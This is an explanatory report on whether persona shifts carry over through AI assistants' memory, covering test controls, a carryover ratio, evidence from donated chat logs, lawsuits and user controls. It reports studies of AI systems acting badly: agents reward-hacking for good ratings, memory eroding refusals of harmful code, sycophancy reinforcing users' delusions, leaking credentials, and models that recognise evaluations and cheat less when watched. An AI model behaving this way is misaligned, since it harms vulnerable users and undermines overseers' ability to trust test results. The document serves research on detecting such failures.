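Memory of any kind changes how an assistant writes. In the simulated conversations of *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026), it shortened the assistants' messages by about 14 words from an average of 251. Conversations also change over time for reasons unrelated to memory. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent on an Enron employee's mailbox from the months before the company collapsed. The agent's mistakes, such as leaking private information, accumulated over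 time with memory, but also without it, because the emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive. A tester who watched only the agent with memory might have blamed memory for all the mistakes.

The first control is a probe session with no memory, which shows how the assistant answers these questions by default. Some cautions come from context, so this condition isn't necessarily the safest. For example, Common Sense Media (2026) found that users could get around Claude's age checks by starting a new chat.

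The second control is memory of a neutral chat with the same number of turns. The best neutral chat probably takes place on the same evening and covers the same job dispute, with an assistant that keeps its ordinary manner. If the neutral chat were about spreadsheets, the comparison would mix Ember's influence with the effect of knowing that the user is unhappy at work. Jain and colleagues found that irrelevant text alone can make some models more sycophantic, so the two stored memories should also be about equally long.

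For the third control, the tester replaces only the self-descriptions in the shifted memory, such as "The assistant is Ember", with neutral lines of the same length. If the probe score hardly changes, a rule against storing self-descriptions would achieve little. The tester should also add just the self-descriptions to the neutral memory, to measure their effect without the rest of the shifted memory.

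### What to score

Because stated beliefs and behaviour can shift by different amounts, as Geng and colleagues found, the tester needs separate scores for five things.

**Self-description** is the easiest part of a shift to ask about. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) asked 12 questions, ten times each, of a model that had taken on a persona called Aura. The questions covered subjects such as inner experience and the morality of AI. A second model graded every answer from 0 (the ordinary assistant) to 9 (Aura). When the researchers edited the model's stored activations to weaken the persona, the average score fell from 5.5 to 2.1, so the scale can detect at least a large change.

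**Values** are easier to detect in choices than in ratings. Ember and the ordinary assistant will both say yes if asked whether honesty matters. A more useful test is to have the user ask for help hiding their resignation from a partner who shares the rent.

**Tone** covers warmth, formality and pet names, some of which software can count. A tester could also have Ember pick up an odd catchphrase during the induction session, then search later replies for it. The search needs no human judgement, but the catchphrase and the character can each return without the other.

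A probe for sycophancy needs either a question with a known right answer or a user who is plainly in the wrong. For the job offer, the scorer could check whether the reply mentions savings, notice periods and the manager's side of the dispute.

**Actions** are what the assistant does with tools, such as sending an email or changing a booking. Al-Tawaha and colleagues replaced real credentials with unique strings, then searched for them in the agent's replies, the files it wrote and the log of its tool calls. The log matters because an agent can leave a secret out of its reply but still write it to a file. *MemRiskBench* (2026) also scores agents by applying fixed rules to records of their actions in 120 scripted episodes. Using only a fifth of the episodes ranked the models in almost the same order and took a fifth of the computation, which could help when a test has to be repeated over many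 sessions.

Questionnaires are easy to run, but a model's answers about its conduct can be a poor guide to what it does. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a model that had tried to attack uninvolved people during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In simulated repeats, the model frequently attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

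Direct questions about identity are still useful, because a change of identity may not show in ordinary chat, as happened with the agents in Fraile Navarro's experiment. The tester should score ordinary replies first and ask the direct questions last, so they can't influence the other replies.

Judge models can disagree with each other, as those used by Ding and colleagues did, and they can also receive information that biases their scores. In *PersistBench*'s check without memory, the judge still received the memories, so it may have marked some answers as sycophantic because they happened to match a belief that the tested model had never received. A blind scorer should receive only the question and the reply. Even then, a reply that opens with "As Ember" reveals which memory was in use, so it may help to mask the name when scoring anything except self-description.

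People should check a sample of the judge's grades. Al-Tawaha and colleagues compared their judge with human annotators on 855 cases and found about 91% agreement. Fraile Navarro used a judge from a different model family and a human coder, and hid the condition from both. Their agreement on whether an agent had lost its identity was 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a later question about who was speaking produced replies that the scoring rules didn't cover, such as "Paul Opus 4.5 under the hood". He kept the original scores and added a second set based on whether the reply first named the persona or the model as the speaker. Both sets led to the same conclusion. For Ember, the rules should specify in advance how to score "I'm Claude, though you can call me Ember".

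### The carryover ratio

The carryover ratio compares the part of the shift that reaches the probe session with the whole shift at the end of the induction session:

carryover ratio = (probe score with shifted memory − probe score with neutral memory) ÷ (score at the end of induction − probe score with neutral memory)

Suppose a score of 0 is the ordinary assistant and 100 is Ember at full strength. The assistant scores 70 at the end of the induction session, 36 in the probe session with the shifted memory and 12 in the probe session with the neutral memory. The ratio is then (36 − 12) ÷ (70 − 12), or about 0.41. A ratio of 0 means memory brought back none of the shift, and 1 means it brought back all of it. A ratio above 1 would mean the character was stronger than at the end of the induction session.

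Subtracting the neutral score removes the effect that any memory would have had. If the tester instead subtracted the assistant's score with no memory (say, 5), the result would be 31 ÷ 65, or about 0.48, and would count ordinary personalisation as carryover.

The third control uses the same formula. If deleting the self-descriptions lowered the probe score from 36 to 26, the ratio would fall to 14 ÷ 58, or about 0.24. More than half of the carryover would then come from other entries, such as the one about warm replies.

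Very different assistants can have the same average score. A ratio of 0.41 could mean that every reply was about two fifths of the way to Ember, or that 41% of replies were as strong as the end of the induction session and the rest were ordinary. Both patterns give an average of 36. The second is harder to notice and possibly worse for the user, so a tester should publish the spread of scores along with the ratio.

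The ratio is also unreliable when the induction session produced little shift. If the assistant had reached only 20 by the end of that session, a probe score of 16 would give 4 ÷ 8, or 0.5, and those four points might be noise. It makes sense to set a minimum shift before the test begins and to report separately how often the induction failed to reach it.

The ratio also does not measure harm. A value of 0.41 for warmth may be what the user wanted, while the same value for missing cautions would be a fault. This is another reason to calculate the ratio separately for each of the five measures.

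### Using the chain to find the leak

A ratio shows that something carried over, but a designer also needs to know which stage allowed it to. The four-factor chain can help identify that stage. It estimates the chance that a particular entry affects a particular conversation, while the ratio measures how strong the effect is. The table shows the chain applied to the Ember entry over 1,000 invented runs.

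| Stage | Chance | Runs left | How to observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product writes the entry | 0.6 | 600 | Read the memory after the induction session |
| The entry survives revision | 0.8 | 480 | Read it again just before the probe session |
| The product selects it | 0.5 | 240 | Check the prompt or the list of sources |
| It changes behaviour | 0.7 | 168 | Compare replies with and without the entry |

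The chance of carryover is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.168. The company that runs the product can observe all four stages, but an outsider may not be able to, because readable summaries and lists of sources can be incomplete.

*Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* reports combined figures for the last two stages, but for facts about the user rather than persona shifts. With memory, assistants used the stored facts in 80.6% of conversations for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 74.9% for Claude Haiku, 57.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 40.1% for GPT-6-luna. Without memory, the same facts still came up in 11.0% to 27.5% of conversations, perhaps because the simulated users mentioned them. Using a fact is also easier than taking on a character. These numbers suggest that the last two stages differ considerably between models, so a result for one model shouldn't be assumed to apply to another.

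Halving any factor halves the product. The chance of carryover would fall to 0.084 if an approval step cut the chance of writing from 0.6 to 0.3, or if a filter cut the chance of selection from 0.5 to 0.25. To choose between them, the designer can run the same chain for the useful entry about the job. A filter that halves selection for Ember but hardly changes it for the job entry is better than one that halves both.

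Detecting carryover also takes many runs when the chance of it is small. If the chance is 0.084 per run, a test with 20 runs has about a 17% chance of finding no carryover, and it takes 35 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

A user who keeps talking to Ember may accumulate several such entries. If ten independent entries each have a 0.084 chance of taking effect, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.084)¹⁰, or about 58%. Without the approval step, it would be about 84%. Approval halves the risk from one entry but reduces the risk from ten by less than a third.

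The entries are unlikely to be independent, however. The same model wrote them, the same user approves them, and a search that finds one is likely to find the others. Suppose that half of all users approve every entry and the other half approve none. The average chance per entry is still 8.4%, but the chance that at least one acts falls to 42%, because it is 84% for the first group and zero for the second. If all ten entries always acted together or not at all, that chance would be 8.4%. The shift would probably be stronger for the users who get Ember back, because several entries would act at once. If the entries reinforce each other, the chance that at least one acts may instead rise. A tester can avoid assuming independence by counting how often at least one entry acts in accounts that hold ten.

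### The nearest existing tests

No published study seems to have followed a persona shift through a commercial memory system and compared it with all three controls, though several come close in different ways.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether agents become less safe as they accumulate memory. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through programming problems for three rounds and condensed its experience into strategies. Nobody tried to corrupt the agent, and its weights stayed the same throughout. The researchers asked it to write harmful code before it had any memory and again with the strategies in its context. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

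This is strong evidence that memory from ordinary work can change behavior on a different task. It is weaker evidence about what in the memory caused the change, because the comparison was with no memory. Strategies of equal length from a harmless source might also have lowered refusals.

In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues gave seven models invented histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, with feedback on each past action. In more than 60% of the test cases, several leading models repeated actions that had earned good feedback, even against the interests of the user or the business. One medical agent, having learned that reassurance pleased patients, suggested deep breathing to someone who had been shot. Without memory, none of the models did anything unsafe. This experiment resembles Ember's case more closely, since an assistant that has pleased a user with sympathy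 may keep offering it when the user needs something else.

Testing only once can miss a shift that appears late. Shao and colleagues ran a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. Its safety was stable until round 60 and then collapsed, so a single test at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. Shortly before the collapse, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as the way to get good ratings.

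The researchers also told agents that memories were "for reference only" and that they must decide independently. This raised the coding agent's refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, reversing about a quarter of the drop that memory had caused.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues have the best protocol to copy. They built an agent's memory from the first part of a long series of office tasks, froze it, ran 40 probes against it, and then repeated this with 200 more tasks in memory, using the same probes. They counted an unsafe reply as a violation only if the unsafe content came from memory and a matched reply without memory was safe. With most of the eight memory designs, violations rose as memory grew. In the simulated medical practice and university office, designs that searched widely reached about 30% to 50%, while one that kept only recent material mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. Shuffling the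 tasks didn't remove the trend, which suggests that the amount of stored content mattered more than its order. The probes had already caused failures in a pilot, so these rates are far higher than users would see in practice.

Each probe in their tests on OpenClaw and a similar platform included one risky note that the agent had written for itself, surrounded by up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, routine developer work. The agents followed the risky note more often as the surrounding memory grew. This is some evidence against the idea that ordinary memories dilute an entry like Ember's, and that the entry would therefore have more influence in a sealed project. However, the routine material involved configurations and services, which may have made handling credentials seem normal. A diary full of spreadsheet questions might not strengthen Ember's entry in the same way.

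Anthropic introduced memory for business customers in *Bringing memory to teams at work* and said that it would keep testing before offering it more widely. Its tests before the wider release in October 2025 covered harmful patterns, over-accommodation and attempts to get around its safeguards, according to BGR's *Claude Memory Is Now Available To Pro And Max Subscribers*. The tests exposed weaknesses, and Anthropic made "targeted adjustments to how memory functions", as quoted in Engadget's *Claude can now compartmentalize as part of a major memory upgrade*.

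These are close to the right questions, and over-accommodation is a large part of what goes wrong with Ember. But the quoted statements include no scores or description of the adjustments, so an outsider can't calculate a ratio from them. Anthropic has since replaced that memory system, so the results may not hold for the current one.

Most studies of persona cover only a single conversation. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) tests a persona under ambiguity, conflict and social influence, and lists errors in summarising across sessions among the topics it doesn't cover. *Layered Mutability* comes closest to testing whether a shift in character carries over, but it lacks the neutral-memory control.

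### When the model recognises the test

The model may recognize a staged evening with Ember as a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from AISI, which tests models before release, reports that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of episodes in one of the tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

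A model can suspect a test without acting differently because of it, and the evidence on whether suspicion changes behavior is mixed. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its results substantially if the stated purpose was correct and worsened them if it was wrong.

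A newer model reacted to a much smaller cue. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. Adding one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line cut the previous version's rate, Fable 5.1's, only from 57% to 53%. The work covers one task and peralice calls it tentative, but it suggests that results from older models may not transfer to newer ones.

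Anthropic looked for signs of test awareness inside Mythos 5.2 and linked them to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company didn't report the size or direction of the effect.

Recognition would distort the carryover ratio most if it were more common with one memory than with the other. This difference is quite likely, because a stored line about Ember is odd enough to raise suspicion and a neutral memory isn't. Suppose the model recognised the test in 40% of the probes with the shifted memory and answered those like an ordinary assistant, scoring 12. For the overall average to be 36, the other 60% must have averaged 52. The ratio without recognition would then be 40 ÷ 58, or about 0.69, instead of 0.41.

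A tester can make the model less likely to suspect a test by never stating what the test is for and by basing the script on real conversations that users have donated. Real people make typing errors, change the subject and come back an hour later, and a simulated user should do the same. The tester can also count how often the model's written reasoning mentions a test under each memory, though a model can suspect one without writing it down. If the counts differ, the tester can report the ratio with and without the runs that mention a test.

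Carryover still belongs in the results when it appears in a run that the model had recognised as a test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating undesired behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated, partly because Mythos 5's justifications for believing this were often invalid.

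## Recognising carryover in deployed assistants

Outside a controlled test, there is much less evidence to show whether carryover has occurred. A user whose assistant seems strange has one account and no neutral memory for comparison. A reviewer investigating a complaint usually has only the old chats. Both have to infer carryover from what the assistant wrote.

### Four signs and their rival explanations

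The clearest sign of carryover is a name or self-image that returns unprompted. If the user asks a spreadsheet question in a new conversation and the assistant signs its reply "Ember", the name probably came from memory, though the user may have put it in their custom instructions months ago and forgotten about it. An odd catchphrase from an earlier conversation is stronger evidence than a popular name, because many assistants might pick the same name when users ask them to choose one, while the catchphrase is very unlikely to return by chance.

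Another sign of carryover is intimacy from earlier conversations appearing in an unrelated task, such as when the assistant uses a pet name while correcting a formula. The main alternative explanation is a model update, because a developer can make an assistant warmer for everyone overnight. The user can check whether other users reported the same change that week.

The assistant may also treat an earlier claim as settled. Suppose Ember said that the manager was working against the user, and the next day's assistant drafts a resignation letter on that basis. The user's prompt could explain this without any memory. If the user asks "How do I get away from a manager who is sabotaging me?", a sycophantic model might accept the claim. A reviewer should therefore check who stated the claim first in the new conversation, and whether it came from Ember or the user in the old one. If it was the user's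 own opinion, the fault is probably memory-induced sycophancy.

The best sign of carryover is that the behaviour stops when the user switches memory off, but a single attempt proves little. If a pet name turns up in one chat out of five for reasons unrelated to memory, a user who switches memory off still has an 80% chance of not seeing it in the next chat. The chance of not seeing it at all falls below 5% only after 14 chats. The evidence is stronger if the behaviour returns when the user switches memory back on.

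A chat without memory may also lack the user's written preferences, and their absence could explain a change in the assistant's behaviour. Claude's incognito chats keep those preferences, so they suit this test better than ChatGPT's unpersonalised temporary chats.

The table shows what each explanation predicts if the user sends the same message again.

| Explanation | Same account, memory off | Fresh account | When it starts |
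|---|---|---|---|
| Carryover | Behaviour stops | Behaviour absent | After the conversation with the shift |
| Model update | Continues | Present | On the same days for many users |
| Custom instructions | Continues until the user clears them | Absent | When the user wrote them |
| The user's own prompting | Continues | Present if the message invites it | Whenever the user writes that way |
| A tendency common to all users | Continues | Present even with a neutral message | At no particular time for this user |

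These explanations can also combine. A model update could cause the assistant to flatter all users, and memory could then preserve the flattering replies it gave to one of them.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, a change to ChatGPT's default model, GPT-4o, could easily have looked like carryover. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update rolled out on 24 and 25 April and made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage, and on 28 April began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

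A user whose assistant started gushing that weekend might well have blamed memory, because ChatGPT had become able to use past chats only two weeks earlier.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The update also included changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI wrote that "in some cases, user memory contributes to exacerbating the effects of sycophancy", but said it had no evidence of a broad increase and gave no figures or examples. The admission deserves some weight because it is unflattering to the company, but it concerns sycophancy in general. OpenAI did not say that a character from one conversation had returned in another.

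An effect limited to some cases would be easy to miss. OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. A few expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. It has since promised to add such tests and to let personality problems block a launch. Its list of improvements doesn't include testing with users' stored memories.

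The withdrawal also created an opportunity to look for carryover. If memory stored notes from those few days, some users' assistants might have stayed more sycophantic after the old model came back. A researcher could compare users' chats from before 24 April with chats from after the rollback:

estimated carryover = change among users with memory on − change among users with memory off

If sycophancy rose from 30 to 38 points among users with memory on and from 30 to 32 among users with memory off, the estimated carryover would be 6 points. This comparison would remove any change that affected both groups equally, but the estimate would be rough because people who switch memory off probably differ from people who leave it on. No published study seems to have tried this.

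### "Spiral" personas

Around the same time, many ChatGPT users began reporting that they had "awakened" their assistant. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) describes at least hundreds of Reddit accounts, found by hand, in which the assistant had taken on a persona with mystical interests, especially in spirals and its own self-awareness. Users often gave these personas a name and a relationship, and posted manifestos on their behalf. Lopez calls many of the personas parasitic because they reinforced users' false beliefs and encouraged them to spread the persona, though some cases looked benign.

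Users themselves credited ChatGPT's memory of past chats, which OpenAI introduced on 10 April 2025. Lopez doubts that it started the wave, because cases had surged at the beginning of April. OpenAI might have been testing the feature earlier, but probably not with enough people to explain the surge. Lopez instead suspects a model update on 27 March. (The post also considers the sycophantic update, but dates it to 28 April, which was the day OpenAI began to withdraw it.)

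The similarity between the personas is also evidence against memory as the main cause. Strangers don't share an account's memory, so memory can't explain why so many of their assistants became interested in spirals. A tendency of the model could explain it, as could texts that users copy from one another. Lopez calls these texts "seeds" if they are prompts meant to produce such a persona, and "spores" if they store the details of a particular one so that it can reappear elsewhere. About half of the seeds that Lopez tried worked on GPT-5. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, likewise describes personas that spread between users and models through seeds and spores, which can happen without any memory in the product.

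But the timing is only evidence about how the wave began. Memory could still have kept a persona going once a user had one, and Lopez seems to allow for this. In a footnote, Lopez names the April memory update as a common cause of these personas and psychosis, to explain why the two so often occur together. The post gives little evidence for that claim. Lopez found few full transcripts, and a Reddit post rarely shows what the assistant had in its context window. The phenomenon declined noticeably from August 2025, which Lopez attributes to OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o. That again suggests the model mattered more than memory.

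Later work supports the view that the model itself contributes to claims of consciousness. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), GPT-4o claimed to be conscious both in ChatGPT and through the developer API, which does not supply a user's ChatGPT memory. GPT-5 avoided such claims in some tests, but in others it still entertained or reinforced the user's delusions. A claim of consciousness in a new conversation is therefore weak evidence of carryover, particularly if the assistant runs on GPT-4o.

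A persona can also recur because the user brings it out again. In one conversation about AI consciousness that Lu and colleagues ran, Qwen 3 32B began by hedging about whether it was aware and ended by uncritically supporting the user's belief in a new theory of AI sentience. A user who asks the same questions in each new conversation could get the same result from a model with no memory.

### Delusions, deaths and lawsuits

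Some reports describe serious illness, and some describe deaths. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 accounts of harm, about half from the people affected and half from relatives, partners and others. Researchers rated delusions as present in 102. In 47 of those, the person believed that the AI was conscious, and in 50 the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. People who reported their length of use had typically used a chatbot for about a year, long enough that memory could have affected later conversations. But survey accounts can't show whether it did, and people who answer a survey about harm don't represent ordinary users.

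Lawsuits make more specific allegations, though so far mostly about the model and OpenAI's conduct. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven suits in California on behalf of six adults and one minor, four of whom had died by suicide. The suits alleged that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. According to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese incident register, OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the complaints.

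More suits followed in 2026. *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports a claim that ChatGPT encouraged the religious delusions of a woman in Alabama who later took her own life. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that a lack of safeguards let ChatGPT deepen his delusions. Even if a court accepted both allegations, they wouldn't establish carryover, because an assistant can reinforce a delusion within a single conversation, or in many separate ones if the user raises it each time.

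Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day in October 2026, after Florida sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety. The states also cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI worked to make users dependent. Memory could contribute to dependency, but a finding for the states on these points wouldn't show that it had.

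Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the groups behind the 2025 suits, announced three more private suits that month. One concerns a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon who died by suicide. His father, Charbel Habib, told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in his son's chats over three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, 2026).

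This detail comes closest to a sign of carryover, because a theme appears to have persisted from one session to the next. However, the count doesn't show who used the words first in each session or whether memory was on. A teenager interested in philosophy might have returned to the subject himself.

The case is one of 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). At the start of December 2026, it was still unresolved in San Francisco whether the company could be held legally responsible. The litigation might eventually provide better evidence about memory, because a court can require a company to hand over records that users don't have.

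### What donated chat logs show

Researchers have also begun to collect complete conversations from people who report harm. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people. A language model labelled each message for 28 features, and the researchers checked a sample. The chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages, and did so at least once in all but one person's logs.

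Carryover can be hard to identify in these logs, even though they cover many separate conversations. They contain clear evidence of repeated induction, in which the user manually brings the persona back. One person asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into several conversations and kept refining it. Others devised coded messages to transfer "their" chatbot to a new session and checked that it was still the same one. A reader who saw only the chatbot's replies could easily mistake the result for carryover. The rituals also suggest that these users didn't trust the product's memory to preserve the persona on its own.

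People can also carry a character between platforms, which no single product's memory could do. Some of those interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* had stayed attached to one character across different platforms.

Ordinary messages can have a similar effect without any ritual. In the study by Moore and colleagues, when a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. These are correlations, and the direction of influence is uncertain.

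Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to work out that direction using nearly the same data. Their statistical model predicts whether the next message will endorse a delusion from earlier messages that did so. It separates four kinds of influence: user on chatbot, chatbot on user, and each on its own later messages. The influence of each message fades over time:

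influence after n turns = initial influence × 2^(−n/h)

Here h is the half-life, the number of turns in which the influence falls by half. Turns are counted as messages from the side being influenced. A user's message strongly influenced the chatbot, but the half-life of that influence was only 0.46 turns. The chatbot's influence on itself had a half-life of 2.52 turns, so a single message would lose about 94% of its effect after ten turns. But the chatbot kept producing new messages that endorsed the delusion, so their effects accumulated. On average, its own earlier messages roughly tripled the odds that its next one would endorse a delusion, the largest of the four effects.

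If this applies to Ember, much of the persona's persistence during the evening came from Ember's own replies. The chatbot's influence on itself should then largely disappear between conversations when memory is off and partly remain when memory is on. Testing this would require a variable for memory, which the study lacks.

Mehta and colleagues also estimate influence from the timing of messages, which doesn't prove cause. One message can help predict another because something else, such as the user's worsening illness, affects both. The automatic labels contain errors too. Human raters judged that about a quarter of the chatbot messages labelled as endorsing a delusion didn't do so.

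Neither study can separate carryover from repeated induction, and no other published study of donated logs seems to have done so. As a first step, a researcher could take every new conversation in the existing logs that opens with a neutral message and count how often the chatbot shows the old persona before the user mentions it. This would rule out the pasted rituals as an explanation, but not custom instructions or the model's own tendencies.

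### What a useful log would contain

To exclude those too, the log needs to include the stored memory text that the product gave the model before each reply. A copy from the start of the conversation isn't enough, because that text can change between messages. The log should also include the user's custom instructions as they stood at the time.

Current exports provide only part of this. The ChatGPT files that Dash and colleagues collected contain the saved entries and the time and model for each message, so a researcher can work out roughly which entries were saved at a given moment. But a saved line about Ember doesn't show that the model received it a week later. Summaries written in the background may also leave no visible trace in the chat.

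The log also needs the exact model version. Moore and colleagues could not identify the model for nine of their 19 participants. Even a correct model name may be too vague. Over a few days in April 2025, "GPT-4o" referred to the sycophantic update, the same update with a new system prompt, and then the earlier model again. Recording the system prompt version too would distinguish all three.

Finally, researchers need matched conversations without memory for comparison. *Tailored to you* shows that this is practical with people. Its participants sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier sessions, while the control group's retained nothing. For persona shifts, a cheaper method would be to run the first message of a donated conversation many times on the same version of the model, with and without the stored text.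 This avoids drawing a vulnerable person into another distressing conversation. Researchers would probably need the company's help, since outsiders can't reproduce the whole prompt and the model may no longer be available.

If the old persona appeared in 12 of 100 replies with the stored text and in 3 of 100 without it, memory would account for about 9 of the 12. If the persona appeared just as often without the text, the reviewer should look at the model or the user's opening message instead.

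Existing studies provide some of what is needed to recognise carryover. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) includes a reporting checklist on which researchers state whether a model had persistent memory, with a warning that other chats can influence its output. This is a sensible minimum, but one answer for a whole study is too coarse for this purpose. Researchers can also obtain long chat histories. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) collected at least six months of chats per person from users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with a median of 364 sessions each.

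A fuller log would hold even more private material than the chats alone, because memory condenses what a person has said over months. Mehta and colleagues plan to release only yes-or-no labels for each message. A study of carryover could do the same with three labels: whether the persona was present, whether the user had mentioned it first, and whether the model had received stored text about it. Other researchers could then check the main result without reading anyone's conversations.

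## Letting users see, correct and undo what was stored

A user who wants to get rid of Ember needs to find the text that keeps bringing Ember back, though they don't need a research log. Some of that text may not appear on the product's memory page.

### What the memory page leaves out

Besides the listed memories, a reply may draw on old chats that the product searches, project files, custom instructions and connected apps such as email. The product may also keep a hidden profile that is longer than the summary users can read. OpenAI says ChatGPT's summary may omit some details, including any that are "unsuitable for the summary". It doesn't define "unsuitable", so users can't tell whether a line about Ember would qualify.

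In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) measured this gap in June and July 2026. They invented two users with 83 personal facts each and mentioned those facts to five assistants in ordinary requests, without asking them to remember anything. They then deleted the chats, left the stored memories in place and looked for the facts in three ways. The table gives the percentage of the 83 facts they found with each method.

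| Assistant | Memory page | Asking what it remembers | Asking about each fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8 | 31.3 | 71.1 |
| Replika | 38.6 | 42.2 | 48.2 |
| Claude | 25.3 | 6.0 | 25.3 |
| Copilot | 0 | 18.1 | 34.9 |
| Gemini | 0 | 16.9 | 30.1 |

Asking "What do you remember about me?" is therefore a poor way to check what an assistant has stored. Even Claude's memory page, which revealed as many facts as the specific questions did, showed only 21 of the 26 facts that the three methods found in total. A denial is also weak evidence that something wasn't stored. Copilot denied storing a user's date of birth when asked directly, then disclosed it in response to an indirect prompt.

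Some of these results are out of date, because Claude has since moved to topic files and Gemini now has a readable summary. The facts in the study were also about users, so it can't show how often a line about the assistant is missing from the page users see.

Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, describes an early ChatGPT memory profile. In spring 2025 he asked ChatGPT to dress his dog in a pelican costume, and the picture included a sign for Half Moon Bay, where he lives. When he asked why, ChatGPT replied that the sign suited the setting and that he had mentioned the town before. Using a prompt shared by other users, he got the model to print a detailed summary of his past conversations, which ChatGPT apparently added to every new chat. The summary covered his programming, his cooking and his fondness for pelicans, and listed 30 of his last 121 messages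 as "good interaction quality". He had been able to browse and delete ChatGPT's earlier saved notes, but his only controls over the new summary were to switch the feature off or archive any chat he wanted left out.

Willison had worried that an occasional request to play a Russian walrus would have too much influence, but the summary recorded that he requests "entertaining personas" and always expects practical content underneath. A good note on Ember would likewise treat the persona as something the user asked for. But Willison's personas were jokes, and a summary might handle an intimate evening less well.

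ChatGPT users can now read and correct a summary, and a Sources panel lists some of what contributed to a reply. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, adherence to users' preferences also rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026. That helps someone with a strict diet, but it would presumably also make ChatGPT follow a stored preference for Ember more closely. Archiving a chat no longer looks like a safe workaround, because OpenAI lists archived chats among the places to clear when removing remembered information.

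### What users can change

The table compares the main controls, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe them for personal accounts. Some controls vary by plan and region.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| View | Summary or list of saved memories | All topics in memory | Saved instructions and, for some users, a summary |
| Correct | Type a correction or tell ChatGPT | Edit a topic or tell Claude | Edit an instruction or the summary |
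| Delete | Delete the memory and its sources | Delete a topic | Delete an instruction or the source chat |
| Pause | Turn memory off | Pause memory | Turn memory off |
| Export | Saved entries appear in data exports | Memory appears in data exports | Google offers an export of the user's information |
| Restore | Version history for saved memories on some plans | Paste an exported copy back in | New summary has a history of changes |
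| If the user deletes a chat | A separate saved memory can remain | Entries made from it remain | Gemini stops personalising from that chat, but saved instructions remain |

The last row is the easiest to get wrong. Under Claude's legacy system, deleting a chat also removed it from the memory summary within a day. In the current system, if a user deletes Tuesday's chat with Ember, any topic Claude wrote from it remains. Deleting only the topic leaves the chat searchable.

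Pausing memory also works differently across products. Claude never adds conversations held during a pause to its memory, but when a user turns ChatGPT's memory back on, it may create new memories from any chats still in the history. An evening chat with Ember could therefore enter ChatGPT's memory weeks later, even if memory was off at the time.

ChatGPT also offers "Don't mention this again", which reduces future references to something without deleting the source. This is useful for a painful subject but not for Ember, because the assistant might stop using the name but keep the manner. Claude users edit a topic by describing the change they want, according to Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory*. They should read the result, since the model can change the wording in ways they didn't ask for.

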